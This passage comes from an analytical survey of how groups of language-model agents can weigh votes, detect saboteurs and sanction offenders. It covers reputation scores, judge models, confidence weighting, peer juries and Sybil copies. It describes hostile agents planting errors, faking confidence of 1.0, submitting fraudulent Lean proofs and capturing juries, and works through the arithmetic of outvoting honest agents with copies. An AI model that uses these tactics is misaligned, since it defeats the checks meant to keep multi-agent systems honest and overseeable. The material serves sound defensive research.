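Johnson tested parts of the protocol on 100 simulated agents, which were short scripted programs, not language models. In the moderate scenario, 40 voted honestly, 15 approved everything, 10 were malicious, 10 malfunctioned occasionally, 10 gamed the rules, 10 copied the voter with the highest reputation, and 5 built up trust to exploit it. In the high-adversity scenario, only 25 were honest, while 20 were malicious and 10 exploited earned trust.

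Over 500 rounds, the agents judged 1,000 entries, half of them good. Five agents reviewed each entry, so each agent cast about 50 votes. Agents earned reputation by voting with the weighted majority, but the program reversed this signal in 15 per cent of cases because a real group's verdict is sometimes wrong. Johnson ran each configuration 30 times and measured precision, the share of accepted entries that were good.

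| Configuration | Precision, moderate adversity | Precision, high adversity |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Without reputation weights | 0.794 | 0.738 |
| Without hidden votes | 0.744 | 0.721 |
| Without debate | 0.825 | 0.803 |
| Without the cap on reputation gains | 0.838 | 0.815 |
| Without sanctions | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Simple majority vote | 0.791 | 0.740 |
| One agent with high reputation decides | 0.690 | 0.621 |
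| Everything accepted | 0.509 | 0.430 |

Compared with a simple majority vote, the full protocol reduced the share of accepted entries that were bad from 20.9 to 17.4 per cent under moderate adversity and from 26.0 to 19.3 per cent under high adversity. Nearly all of this gain came from reputation weighting, because without it the protocol did about as well as a majority vote. The protocol also accepted more of the good entries than a majority vote did, so the gain did not come from rejecting more entries.

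Hiding votes mattered more than weighting them. With visible votes, the protocol did worse than a simple majority in both scenarios. Imitators can use reputation to choose whom to follow, so one well-regarded agent's mistake can spread when votes are visible.

Weighting worked in the high-adversity scenario even though only a quarter of the agents were honest, but the other three quarters did not vote as a bloc. Agents that approve everything are right about good entries, and broken agents sometimes vote correctly. The test would have been much harder if those three quarters had coordinated, especially since agents earned reputation by agreeing with the majority.

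Other parts of the protocol made little difference. Debate had no statistically significant effect, but the simulation modeled it only as an accuracy boost for the agents that took part, so real arguments between language models could help more or less than the simulation suggests. Removing the cap on reputation gains slightly improved precision and concentrated influence in fewer agents.

Sanctions had no effect because they never triggered. Johnson suggests that falling weights may have contained bad agents before they triggered sanctions, or that the thresholds were too lenient. But the results list 3 to 7 per cent of honest and broken agents as wrongly sanctioned, which contradicts the statement that no agent reached even the lowest level. The simulation therefore supports reputation weights and hidden votes, but not the graduated sanctions meant to expel offenders.

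Johnson also replayed 202,315 human ratings from Community Notes, a programme in which users of the social network X rate notes that add context to posts. On notes with 5 to 15 ratings, the protocol matched the programme's verdict 99.5 per cent of the time, against 98.0 per cent for a majority vote. On notes with more than 200 ratings, the protocol did worse, matching 95.0 per cent of the time against 98.2 per cent for the majority vote. Weighting seems to help most when there are few votes. With hundreds of independent voters, the errors largely cancel out, and discounting some votes throws away information.

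### Track records of real language-model agents

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, applied the idea to teams of language models. Each agent starts with a credibility score of 0.5. After every question, a judge model gives the team's answer a reward *R* between −1 and 1 and estimates each agent's contribution *C* to it. The new score is

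old score × (1 + *ηCR*)

where *η* sets the speed of learning. Suppose that *η* is 0.5 and that the team gives a wrong answer with a reward of −1. An agent responsible for 60 per cent of it drops from 0.5 to 0.35, while one responsible for 10 per cent drops only to 0.475.

This rule differs from the Beta formula in two ways. A failure removes the same fraction of an agent's score however long its record is, so past good conduct does not reduce the penalty. And an honest agent that the others outvoted loses little, because it contributed little to the wrong answer. In Johnson's scheme, by contrast, an agent loses reputation for dissenting whether or not it was right.

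The main experiments used five agents, three of them instructed to introduce subtle errors. In most configurations, a coordinating model received all the answers and scores and wrote the final answer, so the scores guided the coordinator rather than weighting a vote. On the school-level mathematics problems in GSM8K, agents based on the Qwen2.5 model scored 75.5 per cent with credibility scores and 65 per cent without. On mathematics and statistics questions from the MMLU benchmark, accuracy with scores stayed near 31 per cent as the number of agents instructed to introduce errors rose from one to four, and never exceeded 24 per cent without them.

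Ebrahimi and colleagues report gains for every model on every task, but their figures include one loss of 7 points, for a chain of Mistral agents on open-ended research questions. Simple majority voting also beat credibility scoring on GSM8K, even though saboteurs were in the majority. Some saboteurs switched to the correct answer during the discussion, which suggests they were not very persistent. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute credibility scoring's weaker result to the judge, which had difficulty assigning credit for multi-step reasoning.

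Much depends on that judge, which in the experiments was GPT-4o mini, a stronger model than the agents. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced it with the small Llama 3.2 model, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54 per cent. The system could cope with a hostile majority because the scores came from a trusted outside model that could often tell right answers from wrong ones, and saboteurs could not outvote it. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that if a judge is good enough, giving it the task directly might be simpler.

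In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each agent keeps its own Beta rating of every other agent, with no central judge. It checks each message it receives for errors and misuse of tools, and can ask other agents for their ratings. It ignores ratings that differ too much from its own unless it already trusts the agent that sent them. Old evidence counts for less with each update, as in Johnson's scheme. The ratings determine which agents receive messages, not how much a vote counts, so a distrusted agent gradually drops out of the conversation.

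With two truthful agents and three instructed to mislead, this system answered 83.0 per cent of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 33.3 per cent when the ratings were switched off. With five of each, it scored 86.3 per cent with the ratings and 53.6 per cent without them. This is good evidence that Beta ratings can isolate saboteurs among real language models. But the same model scored 81.7 per cent working alone and 88.2 per cent in a group without saboteurs, so the group with three saboteurs in five still lost most of the benefit of teamwork.

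### Judging each answer afresh

Some systems weigh answers without keeping a record of who gave them. Chen and colleagues published an early design, BlockAgents, in 2024. According to *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025), it divides agents into workers, which propose answers, and evaluators, which judge them. The first evaluator to assemble a valid block of assessments becomes the leader. The other evaluators debate the leader's proposal for several rounds, and if it doesn't win a majority, a new leader takes over. The blockchain provides a permanent record and a way to pay rewards, but every evaluator has an equal vote.

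Trusted MultiLLMN, a 2025 design that Jo and Park also describe, weights votes by reputation instead of counting them equally. A rotating leader proposes an answer, and the other agents support it only if they consider it better than their own. To pass, the proposal needs support from agents who hold more than two thirds of the voting weight. This is much like a proof-of-stake quorum with reputation in place of stake.

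Jo and Park argue that in both designs, a vote on one leader's proposal can approve a mediocre answer, because agents with even worse answers will support it. A run of hostile leaders can also delay the decision. Their own system, DecentLLMs, therefore has no leader. All workers answer at once, and each evaluator scores every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as logical consistency and whether it contradicts known facts.

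DecentLLMs combines the evaluators' scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. An extreme score pulls this point no harder than a moderate one in the same direction, which limits the influence of a few dishonest evaluators. In one example, eight honest evaluators scored the best answer between 66 and 100 out of 100, and a saboteur gave it 0. The geometric median was 88, while the average would have been 79. This method uses only the current scores, so an evaluator's earlier misconduct does not reduce its influence. However, the system stores signed scores on a blockchain, and Jo and Park suggest that these records could help in choosing later groups.

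DecentLLMs correctly answered 71 of 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Jo and Park report 64 for a two-thirds vote and 50 for a majority vote, but they did not run Trusted MultiLLMN or BlockAgents to get these figures. They assumed that the leader always proposes the worst-ranked answer that could still win enough votes, which probably exaggerates DecentLLMs' advantage. The judges were also generally stronger models than the agents they judged, as in Ebrahimi and colleagues' work.

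In a test on a single question, Jo and Park then added dishonest evaluators to a group of eight honest ones. The system still chose an honest worker's answer with six dishonest evaluators but failed with seven, although honest evaluators were still in the majority. Jo and Park note that the geometric median is easier to manipulate when honest evaluators disagree widely. The false answer in this test contained obvious signs of tampering, such as advertisements, and a subtler false answer might have won with fewer dishonest evaluators.

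### Weighting by confidence

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method, CP-WBFT, found the correct answer to every test question when six of the seven agents were "Byzantine". Six of seven is far above the one-third limit, but the experiment measured something different from what that limit describes.

CP-WBFT weights agents by how confident they are in their current answer and ignores their past conduct. The simpler of its two ways to measure confidence is to ask the model for a number between 0 and 1. The other applies a classifier to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The classifier is trained to recognise patterns that accompany correct answers, and it was right between 84 and 95 per cent of the time in separate tests.

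Each agent then adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. Finally, the group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and the number of supporters matters only in a tie. One confident agent can therefore overrule six hesitant ones, which is how the method works despite such a large majority of bad agents.

The Byzantine agents in this experiment were weaker models that answered as well as they could and did not lie. In one case, Llama 3 was the Byzantine agent and Llama 3.1 the "honest" one. Zheng and colleagues used only ten questions per task, chosen because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one did badly. In the tests that read internal activations, one agent in seven was right at the start of every round, so the method only had to find that agent.

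In the tests with stated confidence, between 59 and 70 per cent of all seven agents' initial answers to the mathematics questions were correct. Even if the one honest agent never made a mistake, the six supposedly malicious agents must have been right more than half the time. On XSTest, which checks whether models can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that sound alarming, the version with stated confidence chose the right answer only 20 to 40 per cent of the time.

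The experiment shows that confidence can help identify the most competent agent when all the agents are sincere. The one-third limit still applies when agents may send any message, including a false statement of confidence. Reading internal activations does not solve this problem when agents belong to different operators, because an operator who controls the model could also falsify the reading.

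Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*. They ran CP-WBFT with four strong agents, two weak ones and one saboteur that gave poor answers and always reported a confidence of 1.0. Agents copy any neighbour that is more confident, so the saboteur's answers spread quickly. When every agent could communicate with every other, the strong agents' accuracy on problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, fell from 78 per cent to zero. On a set of harder problems from the MATH benchmark, their accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 41 and 50 per cent, depending on which agents could communicate.

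Their alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores what agents report about themselves. Each agent scores its own answer and those of its neighbours. Of the answers that score below its own, it discards the lowest, up to *F* of them, where *F* is the number of bad neighbours it expects. It then revises its answer using the rest, and repeats this for several rounds. Lee and colleagues prove that with enough connections between agents, every answer an agent keeps scores at least as well as the worst answer from a reliable agent. The guarantee covers only scores, so an agent that cannot recognise a correct answer may still discard it.

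With this method, the majority of honest agents was right on 77 to 83 per cent of the AIME problems, where CP-WBFT had scored zero. Lee and colleagues also tested four agents based on OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6-sol, with three saboteurs, on problems from HMMT, another competition. The honest majority was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent under CP-WBFT.

However, the four strong agents had all answered every HMMT problem correctly before they communicated, so a simple majority vote on the seven initial answers would have scored 100 per cent. On the MATH problems too, the strong agents finished about where they started, although the weak ones improved. Self-Anchored Consensus is therefore better at limiting the harm that saboteurs do than at improving good agents. It also uses a lot of computation, since seven agents need 91 model calls for six rounds on one question.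 And because it keeps no record, a saboteur's behaviour on one question does not count against it on the next.

### The number of voters in these tests

The schemes draw on different evidence, but all the experiments used a fixed group of agents:

| Scheme | What sets an agent's influence | Does past conduct count? | Largest group tested with faulty or hostile agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative Curation (Johnson) | Beta score and global trust | Yes | 100 scripted agents |
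| Credibility scoring (Ebrahimi and colleagues) | Judge's view of its contributions | Yes | 5 |
| Beta ratings between agents (Li and colleagues) | Other agents' ratings of its messages | Yes | 10 |
| DecentLLMs (Jo and Park) | Geometric median of current scores | No | 15 evaluators |
| CP-WBFT (Zheng and colleagues) | Confidence in its current answer | No | 15 |
| Self-Anchored Consensus (Lee and colleagues) | Each recipient's score of its current answer | No | 9 |

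In each test, the experimenters fixed the number of hostile agents before voting began. Li and colleagues' system lets agents join and leave, but their attack tests also used a fixed mix of truthful and hostile agents. No saboteur could respond to a falling score by adding more voters or abandoning its identity. Under Johnson's rule, a saboteur that returned under a new name would start with the minimum weight, but under Ebrahimi and colleagues' rule, one whose credibility had fallen to 0.1 could return with a score of 0.5.

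## How misbehaviour is established, and who judges it

Every reputation system must judge its agents' conduct before it can adjust their scores. On a proof-of-stake network, validators are slashed for signing conflicting votes, and anyone with the validator's public key can check this evidence without trusting whoever supplied it.

A signed vote proves which AI agent cast it, but not that the agent misbehaved. Suppose an agent votes to accept an entry that gives the wrong year for a treaty. Someone still has to find out the right year and then decide whether the agent lied, malfunctioned or made an honest mistake. Competent judges can disagree about both the year and the reason for the error.

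Johnson therefore treats curating a knowledge base as a different problem from the one Castro and Liskov's protocol solves. That protocol gets computers to agree on the state of a shared record, whereas curators have to agree on whether an entry is good. The main threat to curation comes from biased or incompetent agents.

Some offences by AI agents are as easy to prove as double-signing. If agents sign and date-stamp their messages through a trusted program, anyone can check whether one of them voted twice on the same entry, voted after the deadline or filed more disputes than the rules allow. But an agent can follow every procedure and still do harm, because language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently and invent sources to support them. Johnson concedes that rules about conduct cannot catch this. If the false entry passes, other agents may cite it as a validated source.

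### Where a verdict can come from

The most reliable verdicts come from formal checks, in which a program tests work against exact rules. In the unsorry project, a swarm of AI agents fills gaps in mathematical proofs using Lean, a language for proofs that software can verify. An agent takes an open problem, writes a proof and runs it through Lean's kernel, the core program that checks every step. The check is the same whether the proof came from Claude, Gemini or a simple template solver with no language model. When such a check settles the matter, the group does not need to weight votes.

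A formal check covers only what someone has written down exactly. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but mathematicians still have to decide whether the result is worth having. A program can confirm that a quoted sentence appears in the cited source, which exposes an invented quotation but not a misleading one.

Later events can settle questions that no program can. A forecast comes true or it doesn't, and a software change that ten agents approved may crash the next day. A coalition of agents cannot overturn these results by voting. However, the results come late, and a saboteur keeps its voting weight in the meantime. They also cover only what the group accepted, since nobody finds out how a rejected change would have worked.

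In Johnson's simulation, retractions partly substitute for later events as evidence. When a dispute leads the group to retract an entry, every agent that approved it loses a lot of reputation. Johnson calls this the system's strongest correction signal, but agents decide what to retract, so a retraction is weaker evidence than a crash.

A trusted evaluator can judge work that has no formal check and no quick outcome. When the AI company Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in open-source software, the agents reviewed each other's findings, but a separate arbiter agent made the final decision on whether each one was new and valid. An evaluator may recognise a misleading argument or a pattern of bias. It is unlikely to recognise errors it would make itself, a particular risk if it runs on the same model as the agents it judges. A saboteur also needs to persuade only one judge instead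 of a majority.

Good evaluators are scarce. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, names the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Spot checks save evaluators time, but they work better against agents that misbehave often than against those that wait for a single important decision. An evaluator that reviews a random 2 per cent of votes has a 64 per cent chance of examining at least one of an agent's fifty bad votes, but only a 2 per cent chance if the agent casts just one.

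The easiest way to judge an agent is to compare its vote with the majority's, which can be done as soon as the votes are in. This identifies agents that vote at random and saboteurs that act alone, but it cannot detect an error that most of the group shares.

Some voting methods try to correct for this by also asking voters what they expect others to say. The "surprisingly popular" method picks the answer that gets more votes than voters predicted, so a well-informed minority can win. Johnson chose reputation over such methods because they rely on assumptions about what voters believe about one another, and these may not hold for language models with similar training.

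### Why scoring by agreement is circular

Johnson argues that honest agents will end up with higher scores than malicious ones, but assumes that honest agents already hold most of the voting weight. Johnson acknowledges this circularity and claims only that the system reinforces an existing honest majority, not that it guarantees one will form.

A group of five agents is enough to show this. Suppose that honest agents always vote correctly, that saboteurs always vote together for the opposite, and that each agent's voting weight is its Beta score, with no decay or global trust. Every agent starts at 0.5. After *n* decisions, an agent that has always been on the winning side has a score of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), and one that has always been on the losing side has a score of 1/(*n* + 2).

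| Decisions so far | Score of each winner | Score of each loser | Honest share of weight, 3 honest and 2 saboteurs | Honest share of weight, 2 honest and 3 saboteurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 86% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 93% | 7% |

If three of the five agents are honest, the saboteurs soon have almost no influence, but if only two are honest, the same formula reduces the honest agents' influence just as quickly. In both cases, three agents always agree and win, and two always agree and lose, so no formula that uses only the votes can distinguish the honest agents from the saboteurs.

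A bare majority of honest agents is not enough if they make mistakes. Suppose three honest agents are each right 80 per cent of the time. To defeat two saboteurs in the first vote, all three have to be right, which happens only 51 per cent of the time. If one of them is wrong, the false answer wins. The weights of that agent and the saboteurs each rise to 0.67, while those of the two agents that were right fall to 0.33. In the next vote, even if all three honest agents are right, they only tie with the saboteurs at a combined weight of 1.33, whereas with equal votes they would win 3–2.

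Johnson's dispute process is no remedy once saboteurs hold the high scores, because only agents with high scores can file a dispute or sit on the panel that hears it.

Verdicts from outside the group can correct scores that a dishonest majority has distorted, but it may take a lot of them. In the group with two honest agents and three saboteurs, suppose a reliable auditor secretly checks a share *g* of all decisions. The system scores agents against the auditor's answer on those decisions and against the majority on the rest. An honest agent's score then approaches *g*, and a saboteur's approaches 1 − *g*. The two honest agents outweigh the three saboteurs only if 2*g* is greater than 3(1 − *g*), so the auditor has to check more than 60 per cent of decisions. An auditor that can check only 5 per cent could still restore control to the honest agents if each checked decision counted as much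 as 29 unchecked ones. In either case, the saboteurs must not be able to guess which decisions the auditor will check.

### Google DeepMind's test of peer juries

*AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, a paper Google DeepMind posted on 4 December 2026, tested whether language-model agents could police one another. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026), 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures written in Lean and shared a library of proofs. Most agents ran on two versions of Gemini 4. The researchers carried out more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions.

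Without governance tools, between 44 and 50 per cent of proofs were fraudulent, and the fraudulent ones built up in the shared library. With the tools, the system retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offender and sanctioned no honest agent, although nobody had specifically told the agents to monitor each other. This is much stronger evidence for sanctions than Johnson's simulation, because it involved real language models and actual expulsions.

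The subject matter probably helped, since software can check a proof in Lean. Jurors deciding whether an essay was misleading would have less evidence. But even in this setting, fraud was widespread without the governance tools, which suggests that the ability to check work achieves little unless someone acts on the results.

The tools failed when a dishonest coalition made up about half of the group. It could take over the peer juries that decided on sanctions and use them to remove honest agents. Simple arithmetic explains why half is the dangerous share. Suppose that a jury is a random sample of a large group and decides by majority. The coalition's chance of controlling it depends on the size of both:

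| Coalition's share of the group | Chance of controlling a jury of 5 | Chance of controlling a jury of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 75% |

A larger jury protects honest agents when they are the majority but leaves them worse off when they are the minority. Each wrongful expulsion of an honest agent also raises the dishonest coalition's share of the agents. If the coalition has 50 of 100 agents and expels ten honest ones, it makes up 56 per cent of those that remain.

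A coalition with slightly less than half of the jurors can also succeed, because its members all vote the same way while honest jurors sometimes make mistakes. If 45 per cent of jurors belong to the coalition and one in ten of the others misjudges the case, on average 50.5 per cent vote the coalition's way.

Independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted takeover better than peer juries did, probably because a coalition cannot get its members onto such a jury just by being numerous. However, someone has to choose the jurors, and everyone else has to trust that choice. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, has agents make the rules, software carry them out and humans adjudicate. This keeps a coalition of agents from becoming the judges, but people can hear only a small share of the disputes that fast-working agents could produce.

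### Wrongful sanctions, appeal and recovery

Suppose that 90 agents in a group of 100 are honest and right 80 per cent of the time. The other ten are saboteurs, which are right 60 per cent of the time because they vote correctly on unimportant entries to protect their scores. The group excludes any agent that is right less than 70 per cent of the time. If it judges each agent on ten decisions, it will on average exclude 11 honest agents and only 6 saboteurs. If it waits for fifty decisions, it will exclude about 3 honest agents and 9 saboteurs, but by then the saboteurs will have voted on five times as many decisions.

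A system can act before it is certain if the action is easy to reverse. For content that is illegal or immediately harmful, Johnson lets a designated reviewer hide an entry at once, until a full review determines whether to remove or restore it. Agents that file unfounded urgent reports lose reputation. A system could similarly suspend a suspected saboteur's vote until it reaches a verdict.

Reversing a wrong verdict is much better for an agent than making it earn its reputation back. Suppose an honest agent has *a* = 9 and *b* = 1 under the Beta formula, which gives it a score of 0.90. If a captured jury adds ten bad outcomes to its record, the score falls to 0.45. Without decay, the agent would need 90 good outcomes in a row to return to 0.90, whereas an appeal that deleted the ten false outcomes would restore its score immediately. Johnson's protocol allows such a correction when a supposed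 offender turns out to be broken.

Some agents can return to participating only through an appeal. Johnson requires a minimum score for submitting entries and a higher one for reviewing them. An agent below the submission minimum can do neither, and its score does not change while it is idle. Deleting the false record does not correct decisions the group made in the agent's absence, so a full remedy would also reopen any that its vote could have changed.

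*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure for AI agents, calls for each party that deals with an offender to reduce the offender's standing in proportion to a verified breach, then restore it once the offender has put things right. It compares this to a hunting band's treatment of a member named Cephu. Any member could take part in the sanction, including those with the least status, and it ended when Cephu rejoined the band. Reputation-weighted juries would instead give the members with the highest status the most say over who loses status.

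Agents' willingness to expel one another also depends on how the proposal is presented. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had language-model agents govern a simulated fishery by writing, testing and voting on laws in Python code. When the fishery could not feed everyone, agents readily drafted laws that removed members but often voted those laws down. The same exile law passed 8 per cent of the time when the preview immediately named the agent that would have to leave, and 55 per cent of the time when the law postponed the removal until a future crisis. A gap remained even when voters saw the full code, although most of them described the removal in their own words.

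These agents were deciding whom to sacrifice, not whom to punish, so their reluctance may not carry over to proven fraud. Rehm also found that concern for due process deterred them more than the possible death of a peer. Still, agents may be more willing to approve a general rule in advance than to expel a named offender. That would help a group commit itself to sanctions, but a saboteur could exploit it by drafting a rule that will exclude honest agents only later.

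### Deterring an agent, containing it or deterring its operator

A penalty deters misconduct only if whoever chooses the conduct expects the penalty and wants to avoid it. An agent without memory cannot learn from earlier penalties, and if it has no money either, a fine takes nothing from it. Penalties can limit the harm such an agent does, but they give it no reason to behave better. Johnson's design includes escalating warnings for agents with memory and for attentive operators, as well as limits on activity and loss of privileges, which are meant to contain the rest.

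A system can make up for missing memory by showing an agent its record at the start of each session. Johnson's protocol publishes the rules and each agent's sanctions where agents and operators can look them up. It is unclear how much this would change an agent's conduct. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that models trained on human text may respond to disapproval from other agents, but treats any effect on later conduct as unknown. The effect may also differ between an agent that directs others, a short-lived assistant with one task and a peer from another organisation.

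Language-model agents can be sensitive to wording. In Rehm's fishery, a single sentence of framing could raise the rate of self-removal among agents from 2.5 to 91 per cent. A well-worded warning might therefore work on an agent whose operator wants it to behave, but an operator who wants sabotage can prompt the agent to ignore the warning.

The operator has a memory and usually has money, so it is often the better target. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, approaches AI agents through principal–agent theory, the branch of economics that studies people who act on behalf of others and may not do what those others want. The same kind of reasoning gives a condition for deterring an operator that cares only about its expected profit. Let *G* be the operator's gain from misconduct, *L* its loss from a sanction, *p* the chance of a sanction if its agent misbehaves and *q* the chance if its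 agent is honest. Misconduct does not pay if

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *G*

Wrongful sanctions therefore weaken deterrence as well as harming honest agents. In the example of 100 agents, a judgment based on ten decisions catches a saboteur 62 per cent of the time and wrongly excludes an honest agent 12 per cent of the time, so the loss from a sanction has to be about twice the gain from misconduct to deter it. With fifty decisions, the judgment catches a saboteur 90 per cent of the time and wrongly excludes an honest agent 3 per cent of the time, and a loss about 15 per cent larger than the gain is enough. When an offence is provable, the probability of catching an offender can be close to 1 and the probability of wrongly sanctioning a careful operator close to 0, so the loss only has to be slightly larger than the gain.

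The sanction also has to reach the operator. An anonymous operator can lose as little as the cost of registering another agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes tying every agent to a legal person responsible for its conduct. Johnson notes that laws such as the EU's AI Act already make whoever deploys an AI system responsible for its behaviour, however autonomous it is.

Deterrence can work on careless operators as well as dishonest ones. If operators lose money or access when their agents malfunction, they have a reason to repair them. If an attacker hijacks an agent, the penalty gives its operator a reason to improve security but does not deter the attacker.

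Some future agents may have no operator to deter. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers AI systems that could pay for and extend their own operation without people. Such an agent would need money for computing, so a fine could restrict what it did next. The prospect of a fine might also change its behaviour, depending on how it planned.

Harm can be contained without answering that question. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes controls at the point where an agent's action would have an irreversible effect. The agent can reason and plan freely, but it has to find out what evidence the action requires and supply it. In a knowledge base, for example, an entry could stay unpublished until a program had confirmed that its sources existed. This control works whether the agent is a saboteur or is broken. But if the required evidence includes approval by other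 agents, the system still has to establish who controls them.

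## What cheap copying does to a weighted vote

When an action needs approval from other agents, an operator that controls several of them can supply several approvals. Reputation weighting prevents this only if the operator's total voting weight stays small no matter how many agents it runs.

### The splitting test

To test a weighting rule, imagine that a participant divides everything it has among several identities in whatever way suits it best, then add up their weights. The rule passes if the total is never greater than the participant's weight under a single identity. If *f*(*x*) is the weight of an identity with *x* units of some resource, such as stake, the rule passes when, for all amounts *x* and *y*,

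*f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x* + *y*)

Weight proportional to stake passes, because 100 units have the same total weight however their holder splits them. Most adjustments meant to restrain powerful participants or include weak ones fail. In the first four rows of this table, an operator splits 100 units of stake equally among its identities. In the last row, weight depends on an average score, and each identity has a score of 0.9.

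| Weighting rule | 1 identity | 10 identities | 100 identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to stake | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Equal to stake, up to 10 per identity | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Square root of stake | 10 | 31.6 | 100 |
| Equal to stake, but at least 5 per identity | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Average score | 0.9 | 9 | 90 |

A cap on each agent's weight, like the one in Johnson's protocol, is meaningless if an operator can move the excess to another identity, as Johnson acknowledges. When weight comes from stake, splitting only recovers the weight that the cap took away, so the operator gains nothing by using more than ten identities. Square-root weights have no such ceiling, because dividing a stake into *k* equal parts multiplies its total weight by √*k*. A minimum weight is worse still, because even an identity with no stake adds to the total.

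Some rules pass the test but reward merging. If weight were the square of stake, two holders with 50 units each would have 5,000 votes between them, or 10,000 if they pooled their stakes. Only proportional weight makes both splitting and merging pointless. It doesn't make anyone honest, though, and an attacker with 40 per cent of the stake has 40 per cent of the votes.

### Why a score can be repeated

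Splitting a stake leaves less in each identity, but an average score is a ratio, so it may fall only slightly when the record behind it gets shorter. Under the Beta formula, an agent with 98 good outcomes and no bad ones has a score of 0.99. If its operator had spread the same 98 outcomes evenly over fourteen identities, each would have seven and a score of 0.89. Their combined weight would be 12.4, more than twelve times that of the single agent.

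Using a total instead of an average solves part of the problem. If weight were the number of good outcomes, the fourteen identities would share 98 points. But when fourteen copies vote on the same entry, each can earn a point for being right, even if the operator judged the entry only once. A total therefore passes the splitting test only if earning each point uses up something scarce. A count of blocks would pass, for example, because a miner that divides its machines among ten identities creates no more blocks than before.

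### Ten honest agents against a crowd of copies

Take a group of ten honest agents with a weight of 0.9 each, or 9 in total. Let newcomer weight, the voting weight an identity has before it has any record, be 0.05. An operator that registers *m* copies then has this share of the total weight:

0.05*m* / (9 + 0.05*m*)

With 90 copies, the operator has 4.5 of 13.5 units, or one third. That is enough to block any decision that needs more than two thirds of the weight. At 180 copies, the operator ties with the honest agents, and one more copy gives it a majority. Ninety copies is close to the average on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, where owners had about 88 agents each.

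Lowering newcomer weight helps only in proportion:

| Newcomer weight | Copies needed for one third | Copies needed for a majority | Copies needed for more than two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 19 | 37 |
| 0.05 | 90 | 181 | 361 |
| 0.005 | 900 | 1,801 | 3,601 |

The top row shows the result when newcomers vote with the Beta formula's starting score of 0.5. With that voting weight, 19 newcomers can outvote ten agents with excellent records, even though 0.5 is a reasonable estimate for an unknown agent.

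Scoring agents by whether they voted with the winning side increases the majority's lead, as it did in the earlier group with three saboteurs. Suppose each honest agent's score of 0.9 comes from eight good outcomes and no bad ones, and the 19 copies always vote against the honest agents. The copies win the first vote by 9.5 to 9. This raises each copy's score to 0.67 and cuts each honest agent's to 0.82, which gives the copies 61 per cent of the weight. After three votes they have 69 per cent and can meet a two-thirds quorum by themselves.

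A patient operator needs fewer copies. If each copy behaves well until it has collected eight good outcomes, it too has a weight of 0.9. Five such copies hold one third of the weight and eleven hold a majority, whatever newcomer weight the designers chose. Low newcomer weight therefore protects a group only while the copies are new, unless earning a good record requires the operator to spend resources on each copy.

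### Johnson's bound on Sybil influence

According to a lemma by Johnson, an attacker with *m* Sybil identities gains at most on the order of *m* × *w*_min in voting weight over what it would have with one, where *w*_min is the minimum weight that newcomers have. Johnson argues that an identity can rise above that minimum only by making contributions that honest reviewers accept or by gaining trust that originates with the pre-trusted agents.

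The lemma limits the weight each identity adds but not the number of identities. Johnson concedes that, if *m* is large enough, the copies can outweigh legitimate trusted agents. In the ten-agent example, 18 newcomers have as much weight as one agent with an excellent record. Johnson concludes that a group of AI agents also needs limits on how fast identities can be created, registration costs for operators, and ways to detect coordinated behaviour.

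Johnson's protocol also bans newcomers from reviewing entries, although the lemma includes their votes. If the ban applies to every vote, new copies have no direct influence, and the operator must get each one through the newcomer stage. The work of producing acceptable contributions grows with the number of copies, but the waiting time doesn't, because a thousand copies can wait at once. Johnson calls the delay a weak barrier against patient attackers.

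Copies can also gain trust without earning it. In Johnson's version of EigenTrust, an agent that has given nobody a positive rating spreads its trust equally over all identities, so if 90 of 100 identities are copies, they receive 90 per cent of that trust. The problem is worst when the system starts, because no agent has rated any other yet. Sending this unassigned trust to the pre-trusted agents instead would fix it.

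Copying also weakens the protocol's other safeguards, since many of them apply to each identity separately:

- Even a newcomer can file an urgent report, so an operator can make each unfounded one from a new identity that has no reputation to lose.
- The limit on filing disputes applies to each agent, so an operator with more trusted agents can file more of them.
- Once an entry has reached its own limit of disputes, the protocol freezes it in its current state and alerts a human. An operator with a few trusted agents could use up that allowance with weak disputes against its own false entry, which honest agents could then no longer challenge.

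### A simulated attack on reputation-weighted voting

In *Improving the Resiliency of Decentralized Crowdsourced Blockchain Oracles*, Blanco, Shi and colleagues (2023) simulated a Sybil attack on a blockchain oracle, a service that supplies programs on a blockchain with facts about the outside world. For each statement, the system picked 15 voters at random from a pool of 500 to judge whether it was true or false. Each voter started with one reputation point, gained a point for voting with the winning side and lost one for voting against it.

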